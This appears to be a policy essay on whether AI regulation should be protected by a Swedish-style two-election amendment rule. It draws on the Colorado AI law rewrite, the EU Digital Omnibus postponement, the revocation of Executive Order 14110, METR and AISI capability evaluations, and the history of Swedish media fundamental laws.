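Voters had no part in this. The signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) ends by declaring the act necessary for the immediate preservation of public peace, health or safety. Under Colorado's constitution, that declaration prevents citizens from petitioning for a referendum on the act.

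The new law keeps some of the old duties and drops others.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to avoid it | No such duty, though general anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers | Not required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Required when discrimination comes to light | Not required |
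| Developers' documentation for deployers | Uses, data and limits, plus evaluation methods and steps to reduce risk | Uses, types of training data, known limits and risks, instructions |
| Telling people about AI | Whenever a consumer deals with an AI system | Only when the system materially influences an important decision |
| After an unfavourable decision | Detailed explanation, correction of data, appeal | Plain-language explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

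The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, regards the change as a serious loss. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports among the important protections removed. The law firm Goodwin disagrees that the new law is simply deregulation. Its *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out that banks and credit unions lost their exemptions, and that the law now covers systems that play more than a trivial part in a decision, rather than only those that were a "substantial factor". Companies also can no longer use contracts to pass on their liability for discrimination. Goodwin expects many of them to keep testing their systems so that they can defend themselves in court.

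Goodwin is right that the new law reaches further in some industries, though Consumer Finance Monitor overstates how far when it reports that the exemptions for federally regulated businesses are gone. The signed text still exempts much of health care, apart from hiring decisions, and treats insurers that follow Colorado's separate insurance rules as compliant. But Goodwin's point about testing is a prediction about how companies will react, while the old law would have required risk programmes and assessments. The new law drops the duties that would have made companies look for problems before anyone was harmed, and most of the remaining duties help people only after a decision has gone against them. The state does not expect enforcement to take much work, since the act gives the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, enough for two fifths of one post.

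The people who rewrote the law were largely those who had passed it. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in 2024 and 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both bills, and the two main House sponsors of the 2024 law, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, are also listed as sponsors of its replacement. The signed act names 19 of the 35 senators as sponsors, including Republicans, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) describes broad support from both parties.

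The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it too.

### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The largest group of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police, and a year later to safety components of products such as toys and medical devices.

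On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amending act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, did so on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for embedded systems on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned.

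According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, legislators delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were not ready. Other official guidance was also unfinished, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. The law firm Cooley (2026) likewise explains that companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

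Competitiveness was also a motive, alongside the late standards. In the Council's statement on the adoption, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, Marilena Raouna, called the act a decisive step towards a more competitive Europe. The statement places the act in a wider campaign to cut the burden of EU regulation. A legislature that wants lighter rules has a reason to welcome late standards, so the official explanation may be accurate but incomplete.

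Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, both institutions insisted on fixed dates instead. They also kept a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission had wanted to remove, although companies no longer have to "ensure" that understanding. Companies that judge their own system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, in a simplified form.

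The postponement will have effects after the new dates. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The sixteen-month delay therefore lets more systems onto the market under the old conditions.

The same act also tightened the law. It bans AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies may not supply systems made for this purpose, or systems that predictably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. The Council and Parliament added these bans, which the Commission had not proposed, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office wider responsibility for systems built on general-purpose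 models, with detailed powers to inspect and fine companies.

Critics objected to the Omnibus for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk duties are themselves excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they only delay those duties. Digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights objected that the Commission was reopening protections the EU had only just adopted. The postponement resolves neither complaint, since it keeps nearly all the high-risk duties in the law but companies do not have to comply with them for another year or more.

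### A president revokes an executive order

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main federal AI policy, on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results. It also gave federal agencies many other tasks, such as writing guidance on testing.

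President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it and to undo whatever conflicted with his policy. Congress did not vote on either the order or its revocation.

Sweden's nearest equivalent to an executive order is an ordinance, which the government adopts without a vote in the Riksdag. *The Instrument of Government* requires the government to obtain the necessary information from the authorities concerned and then make its decision at a meeting of at least five ministers. A new government can repeal its predecessor's ordinances in the same way. The two-election rule does not cover ordinances, so a Swedish version of Biden's order would have been just as easy to revoke.

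If Congress had put the reporting duty in an ordinary statute, Trump would have needed both chambers to repeal it. If a two-election rule had protected that statute, a repeal bill introduced on his first day could have had its second vote in January 2027, after the November 2026 congressional elections.

### The three reversals on a Swedish calendar

The table applies a two-election rule with a ten-month notice period to each change. This assumes that the rule protects a law's starting date as well as its duties, that no committee waives the time limits, and that everyone introduces the same proposals on the same days. Colorado elects its whole House and about half its Senate every two years, most recently on 3 November 2026 and next on 7 November 2028. The next European Parliament election is in June 2029.

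| Change | When it happened | Earliest date under the rule | What would have applied until then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado postpones its law | August 2025 | January 2027 | The 2024 law, from 1 February 2026 |
| Colorado replaces its law | 14 May 2026 | January 2029 | The 2024 law, with enforcement suspended for as long as the April 2026 agreement lasted |
| EU adopts the Digital Omnibus | In force 27 July 2026 | July 2029 | High-risk duties from 2 August 2026 (stand-alone) and 2 August 2027 (embedded), without the new bans |
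| President revokes Executive Order 14110 | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | Nothing, because the rule does not cover executive acts |

Under the Swedish rule, Colorado's replacement bill would have come four months too late for the 2026 election to count as the one required between the two votes. With ten months' notice, the deadline for introducing the bill would have been 3 January 2026, before the working group had published anything. The nine-month notice period that Sweden uses until April 2027 would have moved the deadline only to 3 February. The new legislature could have held the first vote in January 2027 at the earliest, and the legislature elected in November 2028 could have held the second in January 2029 at the earliest.

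A waiver would have made a large difference in Colorado. If a committee like Sweden's had set aside the time limits in May 2026, which is plausible given the support from both parties, the second vote could have followed in January 2027, and the new law would have taken effect only days or weeks after it actually did. A waiver would not have sped up the Omnibus, because its proposal easily met the notice period and the EU had no parliamentary election before 2029.

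The delays differ widely because they depend on election calendars, not on the importance of the rule or the quality of the reason for changing it. The EU comparison is also looser than it appears in the table, because only the European Parliament faces a single election, while the governments represented in the Council change at different times.

Protecting Colorado's 2024 law from amendment would not have restored its enforcement. The attorney general had promised not to act until the court ruled on xAI's request, and xAI did not have to make that request until the state had finished its detailed rules. The law allowed but did not require the attorney general to write those rules. It could therefore have remained law until 2029 without anyone enforcing it, and individuals had no right to sue under it.

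### Why the rule would have made short postponements impossible

The two-election rule delays a repeal, but it can prevent a postponement altogether. In August 2025, Colorado's legislators wanted to move the starting date of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. Under the rule, they could not have taken the second vote until January 2027, after both dates had passed and the law had been in force for almost a year.

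The same would have happened in the EU. By July 2029 the new Parliament would be voting on whether to move the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, dates that had already passed. Because both votes must be on identical wording, it could not replace them with later ones. Knowing this, legislators would have had to propose a much longer postponement in 2025, perhaps to 2030, or suspend the duties completely and hope to agree on new ones later. The rule is supposed to protect the high-risk duties, but it might have encouraged legislators to weaken them further.

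The new EU bans would also have waited until 2029 because they were in the same act. Their supporters could have moved them into a separate text, but that text would also have needed two votes if the rule covered every change to the AI Act. A one-way rule, which makes only weakening harder, would have let the bans through.

Drafters could have avoided the problem by leaving the starting date outside the protected text. The Instrument of Government allows the Riksdag to authorise the government to decide when a statute, or part of it, comes into force. The Commission's idea of starting the duties once standards were available would have had a similar effect if the AI Act had included it from the beginning. But anyone who can set a starting date can also keep postponing it, and legislators postponed the original dates in the Colorado and EU laws before they weakened anything else.

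### The same rule would have delayed the original laws

Adding a provision to Swedish fundamental law takes the same two decisions as removing one. If Colorado had followed this rule for its 2024 law, there would probably have been nothing to repeal in 2026. Lawmakers introduced the bill in April 2024, about seven months before that November's election, which was too late to meet the notice period. The bill would have had to wait for the November 2026 election, and its second vote would have come in January 2027.

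The AI Act would have nearly met the Swedish rule's timing requirements. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024, less than three months before the June 2024 election. Under Sweden's older rule, the new Parliament could have confirmed it that July. Sweden's new four-month limit would have required the first vote by early February, so the March vote would have been too late and the second vote would have had to wait until 2029. Negotiators had reached a political agreement in December 2023, so they could probably have held the first vote in time if they had known about the deadline.

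Colorado's law may also have passed partly because it was easy to amend. Polis had doubts about the bill but signed it, and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. If improving it had required two votes with an election between them, a veto would have been the safer choice for him.

### Who weakened the rules, and how quickly

Only the American executive order was repealed by opponents who had won an election and acted before anyone could stop them, which is the danger usually cited as the reason to protect AI safety law. That order was not a statute. In Colorado, the law's own sponsors replaced it. In Europe, the Commission that proposed the postponement had the same president, Ursula von der Leyen, as the Commission that had proposed the AI Act.

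The sponsors may not have changed their minds freely. Colorado's Democrats faced a governor with doubts, a lawsuit, a hostile federal government and a law due to take effect in two months. They may have rewritten the law to avoid losing all of it in court. EPIC notes that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may make parts of the lawsuit moot. A two-election rule would have ruled out a quick rewrite. The state would have had to defend the original law in court, where it might have won, or might have lost in a ruling that also damaged similar laws elsewhere.

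Both legislatures acted quickly at the end, but pressure for change had built up slowly. Colorado passed its replacement in 13 days, after two years of failed attempts. The Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. Even an ordinary Swedish statute would rarely pass as quickly as Colorado's, because a bill on automated processing of personal data normally goes first to the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that comments on drafts. The Riksdag can skip that step if the delay would cause serious harm.

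The Colorado law survived those two years because no coalition could agree on a replacement. Its duties remained in law, and only their starting date changed. The law was replaced once the two parties agreed on a new text. A two-thirds requirement would probably not have saved it either, since support from both parties suggests that the new text could have reached two thirds in each chamber.

An election took place between adoption and reversal in all three cases. Colorado voted in November 2024, six months after the law passed. The European Parliament that approved the AI Act was replaced by a new one four months later. The United States elected Trump between Biden's order and its revocation. But the Swedish rule requires an election after the first vote on a specific repeal, so that voters can know what they are confirming. Colorado's replacement and the Digital Omnibus did not exist in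 2024, so nobody could have voted for or against them.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so American voters had notice before they elected Trump, who then repealed it. Probably few of them chose a president because of AI reporting duties, but this repeal, the fastest of the three reversals, came closer to the Swedish model's test of public consent than either of the legislative changes did.

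### Whether delay would have preserved a workable rule

In the EU, a Swedish-style delay would have kept in force duties that companies and authorities were not ready for. The duties did not legally depend on the official standards. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply, but it can also try to show compliance in another way. In the years when the standards were missing, complying would have been expensive. Large companies might have managed it, but smaller ones would have had more difficulty. The duties would also have been hard to enforce, with few inspections in countries that had no working authority.

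The bodies that write the standards, and the governments that had to set up authorities, were already late while the August 2026 deadline was still law. They had known the date for two years before it arrived, and the first proposal to postpone it came only nine months ahead. They might still have worked faster, and the standards might have been ready sooner, if they had known that the deadline could not be moved.

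Nobody knows whether Colorado's law was workable, because it never took effect. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates criticised it from the start. If it had begun in February 2026, legislators would at least have had evidence on what the impact assessments cost and whether they caught any discrimination. The case for delaying changes to the law is stronger in Colorado than in Europe, because Colorado's duties did not depend on official standards that were missing, and deployers could use an existing federal guide to managing AI risk. But the lawsuit would have interrupted this test of the law unless the attorney general had chosen to keep fighting it instead of agreeing to wait.

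Biden's reporting duty was already in use by January 2024, when the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using it to obtain safety test results from developers. Of the three sets of rules, a delay in repealing this one would most clearly have preserved working oversight under a hostile successor. But it was also the only one that Congress would have had to make law before a Swedish-style rule could protect it.

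## What slow amendment costs when the technology changes fast

If a two-election rule had protected Biden's reporting duty, the duty and its exact wording would have lasted until at least January 2027. The rule slows every change to a protected text, including updates that supporters of AI oversight want. The harm from this delay depends on how much the technology changes while a proposal is pending.

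### Doublings while a proposal waits

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, for 2019 to 2025, was about seven months (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

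If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table shows this growth for both doubling times over three periods in the Swedish procedure as it will work from April 2027.

| Period | Length | Doublings at 3.6 months each | Growth | Growth if each doubling takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest gap between the two votes | 138 days | 1.3 | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
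| Notice before the election | 10 months | 2.8 | About 7 times | 2.7 times |
| Parliamentary term | 4 years | 13.3 | About 10,000 times | About 120 times |

These figures are arithmetic, not a forecast. In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. Ten thousand times that is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work, and METR could never time a person on such a task. It already has to estimate many human times. In its January 2026 test suite, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Progress is also uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

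Even at the slower rate, the horizon almost triples during the notice period, so a clause that describes what AI models can do would probably be out of date by the time it took effect. A clause that lets an authority inspect developers would stay current for longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

### A test solved in April and a harder one by December

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was small and weakly defended,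 no one tried to stop the attack, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI then built harder networks. By 1 December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. But AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

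Suppose a member of the Riksdag had responded to the April result by proposing a constitutional duty on the state to test AI models for such abilities before release. The notice deadline for the September 2026 election had passed in December 2025, so without a waiver or an extra election, the proposal would have had to wait for the election of 8 September 2030. The second vote could have come on 23 September 2030 at the earliest, almost four and a half years after the April result, whereas the models took less than eight months to get from AISI's weakly defended network to its hardest one.

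The wording of the clause would have mattered a great deal. A threshold covering only models that could take over a network like the one in the April test would soon have been a poor guide to danger. AISI warned in April that tests on networks without defences would no longer distinguish between the most capable models. A general duty to test for dangerous abilities would have been as useful in December as in April.

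The Riksdag could have imposed the same duty by ordinary statute in 2026 and protected it in fundamental law later. The delay would have left the duty open to repeal by a simple majority for a few years. Slow amendment does more harm when fundamental law already regulates a subject in terms that no longer fit, because an ordinary statute may not contradict those terms. Sweden has run into this problem repeatedly with its media laws.

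### Fundamental laws about particular media

Sweden had no counterpart to the Freedom of the Press Act for broadcasting and "technical recordings", such as films and discs, until the Riksdag adopted the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression in 1991, which took effect in 1992. Both laws prohibit censorship, protect journalists' sources and make a single person legally responsible for what a publication contains, but only in the media they describe.

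*En översyn av tryck- och yttrandefriheten* (2012), the final report of Yttrandefrihetskommittén, a cross-party committee on freedom of expression, explains why the laws refer to technology. One person can answer for a publication only if that person controls its content and the content exists in a fixed form. Successive inquiries concluded that mass media met these conditions but demonstrations, stage performances and exhibitions did not. Because mass media depend on technology, the laws had to refer to it.

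New media therefore stayed outside until the Riksdag added them. The committee's report gives several examples.

| Technology | In use | Protected by fundamental law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stencil duplicating | Invented in 1873, good for about 1,000 copies by the early 1900s | 1978 |
| Radio | Regular broadcasts from 1925 | 1992 |
| Media companies' databases | A few years before 1992 | 1992 |
| Other people's databases and websites | 1990s | About 2002 |
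| Digital cinema | Spreading by 2009 | 2011 |

Radio went 67 years without constitutional protection. The amendment procedure explains little of that delay, since Sweden held many elections in that time. The parties either disagreed or had other priorities. They protected digital cinema much faster. A committee proposed the change in 2009, and it took effect on 1 January 2011, after the 2010 election. But two years is still a long time in consumer technology. The share of Swedish households with an MP3 player rose from 3 per cent to over 50 per cent in six years, and had begun to fall by 2012.

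Online publishing gained constitutional protection through what lawyers call the database rule. The rule automatically protects databases run by the editorial offices of newspapers and broadcasters, and anyone else can get the same protection with a publication certificate (*utgivningsbevis*). The committee described the rule as complicated and hard to understand. Newspapers had begun to let readers post comments that no editor checked first, and under one possible reading of the rule, a whole website then lost its protection because outsiders could change part of it. The committee proposed an amendment to limit the loss to the comments. It also wanted a new provision for newspapers' digital archives, after a 2003 Supreme Court decision had placed them under a different rule from the one publishers had relied on.

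### A draft that named no technology

The government had asked the committee to look for a constitutional text that did not depend on technology. In 2010 the committee published three models for debate. Protection could depend on whether someone openly took responsibility for a publication, whether the publisher was a professional media business, or whether the purpose was journalistic, literary or artistic, or was to influence opinion. Most of the organisations that commented were sceptical, and some feared that the models would weaken freedom of expression. The committee then drew on all three models to draft a complete new fundamental law, which would have protected "media intended for the dissemination of opinions to the general public", whatever technology they used.

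The committee eventually rejected its own draft because no one could be sure what it covered. A printed package might count as a mass medium if a company used it mainly to spread a message. Media companies would have been protected automatically, but the committee could not decide whether to identify them by turnover, number of employees or both. People thinking of giving information to a publisher would not have known whether the law protected them as sources. The committee accepted that the existing laws also had unclear limits, but it expected the new one to have more. It kept the old laws and proposed a long list of fixes.

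An AI clause could cover models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, which is easy to check but would not cover a dangerous model that needed less. It could instead cover "advanced AI systems", wording that would last longer but leave companies and courts to argue about who has to comply. In an ordinary statute, parliament can choose the precise term and update it when necessary, but in fundamental law every update has to wait for an election.

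Sweden has partly avoided the choice by using broad terms for groups of technologies. "Technical recordings", for example, covers both discs and video, and "radio programmes" includes television. The committee thought such terms had made the laws less dependent on technology. The terms delayed the next amendment, but the Riksdag still had to add databases and then digital cinema.

### Publication certificates and personal data

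Publication certificates created a conflict with data protection law. EU law restricts what companies may do with information about individuals, but some search services that publish such information hold certificates that bring them under the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression. A privacy rule in an ordinary statute can't restrict what these services publish unless Sweden's fundamental media laws allow it.

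The 2012 committee's draft would have removed constitutional protection from some uses of personal data by publishers other than media companies, to avoid a conflict with the EU's data protection directive of the time. The committee dropped this exception when it abandoned the draft.

In 2025, more than twenty years after private websites first gained access to constitutional protection, members of the Riksdag were still proposing changes to how far it should extend. Konstitutionsutskottet's *Tryck- och yttrandefrihet, massmediefrågor*, a report from the 2025/26 session, covers motions on personal data and digital search services and recommends rejecting all of them. Slow procedure is only part of the reason the debate has lasted so long. Many people regard any exception to the media laws as a threat to press freedom and would probably resist it under an easier amendment rule too.

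### Accessibility rules that waited for an election

On 17 April 2019 the EU adopted a directive requiring companies to make many products and services accessible to people with disabilities. Member states may not keep national rules that depart from it. According to *Konsekvensutredning* (2025), by the Swedish Agency for Accessible Media (MTM), a Swedish inquiry concluded in 2021 that Sweden could not apply the directive fully without amending its fundamental laws.

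The obstacle was how the media laws define what they protect, which Konstitutionsutskottet's *Tillgänglighetskrav för vissa medier* explains. Packaging and instruction leaflets made on a printing press count as printed matter, so the Freedom of the Press Act limits what the state can require them to contain. An e-book that reproduces a printed book can count as a supplement to it and fall under the same act. An e-book without a printed original can fall under the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, as can some online shops and some services that give access to television programmes. A single EU requirement for e-books therefore needed changes to two fundamental laws.

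In 2023 Sweden passed an ordinary accessibility act that does not apply where it would conflict with the media laws. The parliamentary committees on the constitution and on social affairs said they expected the government to promptly examine whether constitutional amendments were needed. The act took effect on 28 June 2025, according to Mediemyndigheten, Sweden's media regulator, and still contained that exception.

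The inquiry into the constitutional question, Utredningen om mediegrundlagarna och tillgänglighetskrav för vissa medier (2025), delivered its report in January 2025. The government sent its draft, Regeringen's *Tillgänglighetskrav för vissa medier* (2025), to the Council on Legislation on 2 October. The Committee on the Constitution endorsed the bill on 16 April 2026, and the Riksdag took its first decision that spring.

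The amendment lets ordinary law set accessibility standards instead of writing them into fundamental law, provided that the standards are meant to give people with disabilities access and follow from an EU obligation. Ordinary law will be able to require accessible product information and certain technical functions in e-books, but not change what the author wrote. It will also be able to require network owners to pass on subtitles and interpretation from commercial broadcasters, as it already can for public service programmes. The Riksdag can follow later changes in EU requirements by ordinary statute, but it may need another amendment if Sweden wants to go further than the EU.

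The planned starting date is 1 January 2027, more than seven years and eight months after the directive and 18 months after the rest of the accessibility rules took effect. The committee's report on the amendment records no opposing motions or dissenting members, so political resistance does not explain the wait.

A protected AI clause could cause the same kind of conflict. The EU also regulates AI and can change its rules within months, as it did with the Digital Omnibus. If a later EU law contradicted an AI clause in Sweden's fundamental law, Sweden might be unable to change the clause for years. The 2012 committee argued that the EU must respect the principles of Sweden's media laws as part of the country's national identity. That argument would be harder to make for rules on AI inspections.

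### Private files that became public records

The public's right to see official documents, also part of the Freedom of the Press Act, dates from 1766. The Riksdag extended the right to computer records in 1974 and added them to the legal definition of a document in 1976, according to the government's draft of the second amendment, *Insyn i handlingar som inhämtas genom beslag och kopiering vid husrannsakan* (Regeringen, 2025). With some exceptions, a document becomes official when an authority holds it and has either received it or drawn it up.

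In 2018 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a file on a device seized by the police becomes an official document once the police can read it. Anyone may then ask to see it. Secrecy rules can still prevent its release, but an official has to review the material first. According to the draft, a computer with one terabyte of storage can hold 250 million pages of text or 500,000 photographs. The police normally have to copy all of it, including private files unrelated to the case, and the owner may be the victim of the crime.

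The law also put the police in a contradictory position. Procedural law can forbid them to open certain files, such as those containing information covered by professional confidentiality. But if someone requests those files, the Freedom of the Press Act requires the police to go through them and decide whether they are secret.

This time the trouble came from general wording. The definition from the 1970s covered every new device, so it reached much further once people began to carry their photographs, messages and accounts on their phones. A broad AI clause could go wrong in the same way. For example, a duty to publish the results of safety tests might be harmless today but dangerous if those results one day included working instructions for an attack.

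Under the amendment, files from a seized or copied device will not be official documents unless someone adds them to an investigation or to the authority's other work. According to Konstitutionsutskottet's *Insyn i handlingar som inhämtas genom beslag och kopiering vid husrannsakan*, a quick look through the files is not enough, and an official must take some active step, such as copying or printing a file or noting that it is relevant. Nearly all the organisations the government consulted supported the change or did not object. The Swedish Union of Journalists and two publishers' associations opposed it, arguing that no one had shown a need for such a far-reaching exception. The law faculty board at Lund University pointed out that the reach of a fundamental law could now depend on decisions by individual officials.

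The two amendments passed through similar stages.

| Stage | Accessibility | Seized records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need arises | 17 April 2019 (EU directive) | 2018 (court ruling) |
| Inquiry reports on amending fundamental law | January 2025 | November 2024 |
| Draft goes to the Council on Legislation | 2 October 2025 | 9 October 2025 |
| Committee on the Constitution endorses the bill | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 |
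| Election | 13 September 2026 | 13 September 2026 |
| Planned start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Total lag | 7 years 8 months | More than 8 years |

Both starting dates depend on a second decision by the newly elected Riksdag. In each case, less than nine months separate the first vote from the planned start, a small part of the total time. On the seized records, the government did not appoint an inquiry until 14 December 2023, more than five years after the court's ruling.

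The election calendar may still have slowed the earlier stages. To use the 2022 election for the accessibility amendment, the government had to notify the Riksdag by 11 December 2021, the year the first inquiry identified the problem. Once it missed that date, only an extra election or a committee waiver could have brought the amendment into force before the 2026 election, so officials had little reason to finish quickly. Both drafts reached the Council on Legislation in October 2025, about two months before the notice deadline for 2026. If an ordinary majority could have changed the media laws, the government might have tried to close the gap before the accessibility act took effect in June 2025.

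### Whether the wait improves the text

The Riksdag defends the delay as time for reflection, and supporters of a protected AI law could add that hasty drafting also causes problems. Colorado's legislators passed their 2024 AI law within weeks and then spent two years trying to fix it.

The amendment on seized records improved during its preparation. The draft of October 2025 covered devices that an authority had seized in any "investigation". The version that the Committee on the Constitution endorsed in April 2026 covers only devices seized in investigations of crime or criminal activity, so it removes less from public view. But the government made that change before the first vote, after an inquiry, a public consultation and an opinion from the Council on Legislation. An important ordinary bill would also go through these steps, and they do not require an election.

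Between the two votes, members of the Riksdag can decide whether they still want an amendment, but they cannot change its wording. The Left Party supported the amendment on seized records but objected to its transitional rule, under which the new law can apply to requests made before it takes effect if the authority has not yet decided them. The Council on Legislation had advised the government to apply the old law to those requests. The Riksdag adopted the government's version as a pending proposal, which fixed the wording of the transitional rule.

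Slow amendment is a serious weakness for AI law. At its recent rate of growth, METR's time horizon would more than double in even the shortest gap between the votes. If a new kind of model appears during those months and the pending clause does not cover it, members must choose between a clause they know is incomplete and no clause.

The delay could improve the wording, because people draft more carefully when a mistake is hard to correct. The 2012 committee may be an example, since it tested its draft against awkward cases and gave it up when the answers were unclear. But the same caution left Sweden with laws whose faults the committee had just described. Drafters who can't easily correct a mistake have a reason to keep a familiar problem instead of risking a new one. That may be acceptable for newspapers and broadcasters, whose rules have had centuries or decades to settle. Legislators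 have much less experience of regulating AI, so their first attempt is more likely to need correcting.

### What a committee waiver can speed up

Another reply is that Sweden can already move quickly when its parties agree, because five sixths of the Committee on the Constitution can waive the time limits. In the example from April 2026, a waiver would have let the proposal on AI testing go ahead despite the missed deadline. The Riksdag could have taken the first decision before the September election and the second in the autumn. The clause could then have taken effect on 1 January 2027, less than nine months after the AISI result and not much later than an ordinary statute.

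But a waiver can't replace the election. It helps only when a proposal comes too late for the normal notice period but still before election day, which from April 2027 will mean the last ten months of a term, or about a fifth of it. Earlier in the term, a proposal can meet the deadline without a waiver but must still wait for the election. When the Riksdag passed the accessibility act in 2023, even a unanimous committee could not have brought the missing amendment forward from 2026.

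If the need for an amendment is equally likely to arise at any point in a four-year term, the average wait from notification to the earliest possible second vote is almost three years. If the committee always grants a waiver when one would help, the average falls to about two years. Both figures leave out extra elections and the time an inquiry takes before anyone can introduce a proposal.

The second AISI result came eleven weeks after the Swedish election of 2026. Even if all 349 members of the Riksdag wanted to amend the constitution in response, they could not do so before September 2030 unless Sweden held an extra election.

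## Which parts of an AI law could be put beyond an ordinary majority

An outdated clause in fundamental law stays in force at least until after the next election. Protection therefore suits the parts of an AI law that go out of date slowly, and it is worthwhile only where a quick repeal would do damage that a later parliament could not easily undo. A legislature could protect technical thresholds, general duties, an oversight body or the procedure for changing the rules. These differ widely in how quickly they go out of date and in how hard it would be to undo the damage from a quick repeal.

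| Part of the law | Example | How fast it goes out of date | Damage from a quick repeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical threshold | The rules cover models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Months to a few years | Moderate, since a later majority can restore the number |
| General duty | Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before release | Several years | Serious, since nobody can recall some of the models released in the gap |
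| Oversight body | An independent authority may inspect developers | Slowly | Severe, since staff and expertise take years to rebuild |
| Amendment procedure | Abolishing the authority takes two votes with an election between them | Hardly at all | Every other protection becomes easy to remove |

A computing threshold can become outdated even if nobody changes it. Suppose that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 calculations with an eighth as many, and would fall outside the rules. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 calculations as its threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, but it lets the European Commission adjust the figure by delegated rule as algorithms and hardware improve. A delegated rule is a detailed rule that a government or agency sets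 under powers given to it by a statute.

A duty to test for dangerous abilities lasts longer than a numerical threshold because it doesn't depend on a number. Some of the harm from repealing it is permanent, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can copy them and nobody can recall every copy.

An authority can adapt its methods as the technology changes, but it takes a long time to set up, as EU member states found when they had to create supervisors for the AI Act. A government could close one in a single parliamentary session, and the next government might need a full term to replace it.

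The amendment procedure has to be at least as hard to change as the provisions it protects. If a simple majority can delete a two-thirds requirement, it can do that first and then abolish the authority that the requirement protected.

### The two levels of the Riksdag Act

Sweden's law on parliamentary procedure, the Riksdag Act (Riksdag, 2014), already separates principles from details. Supplementary provisions appear directly below the main provisions they add detail to. The Riksdag can change a supplementary provision like any ordinary law, but changing a main provision requires either two decisions with an election between them or a single three-quarters vote.

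| Subject | Main provision | Supplementary provision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First meeting after an election | The order of business | The meeting starts at 11 a.m. |
| Planning | The Speaker decides when the chamber meets | The Speaker first confers with the Riksdag Board |
| Riksdag's administration | A board leads it | The board has the Speaker and ten other members |
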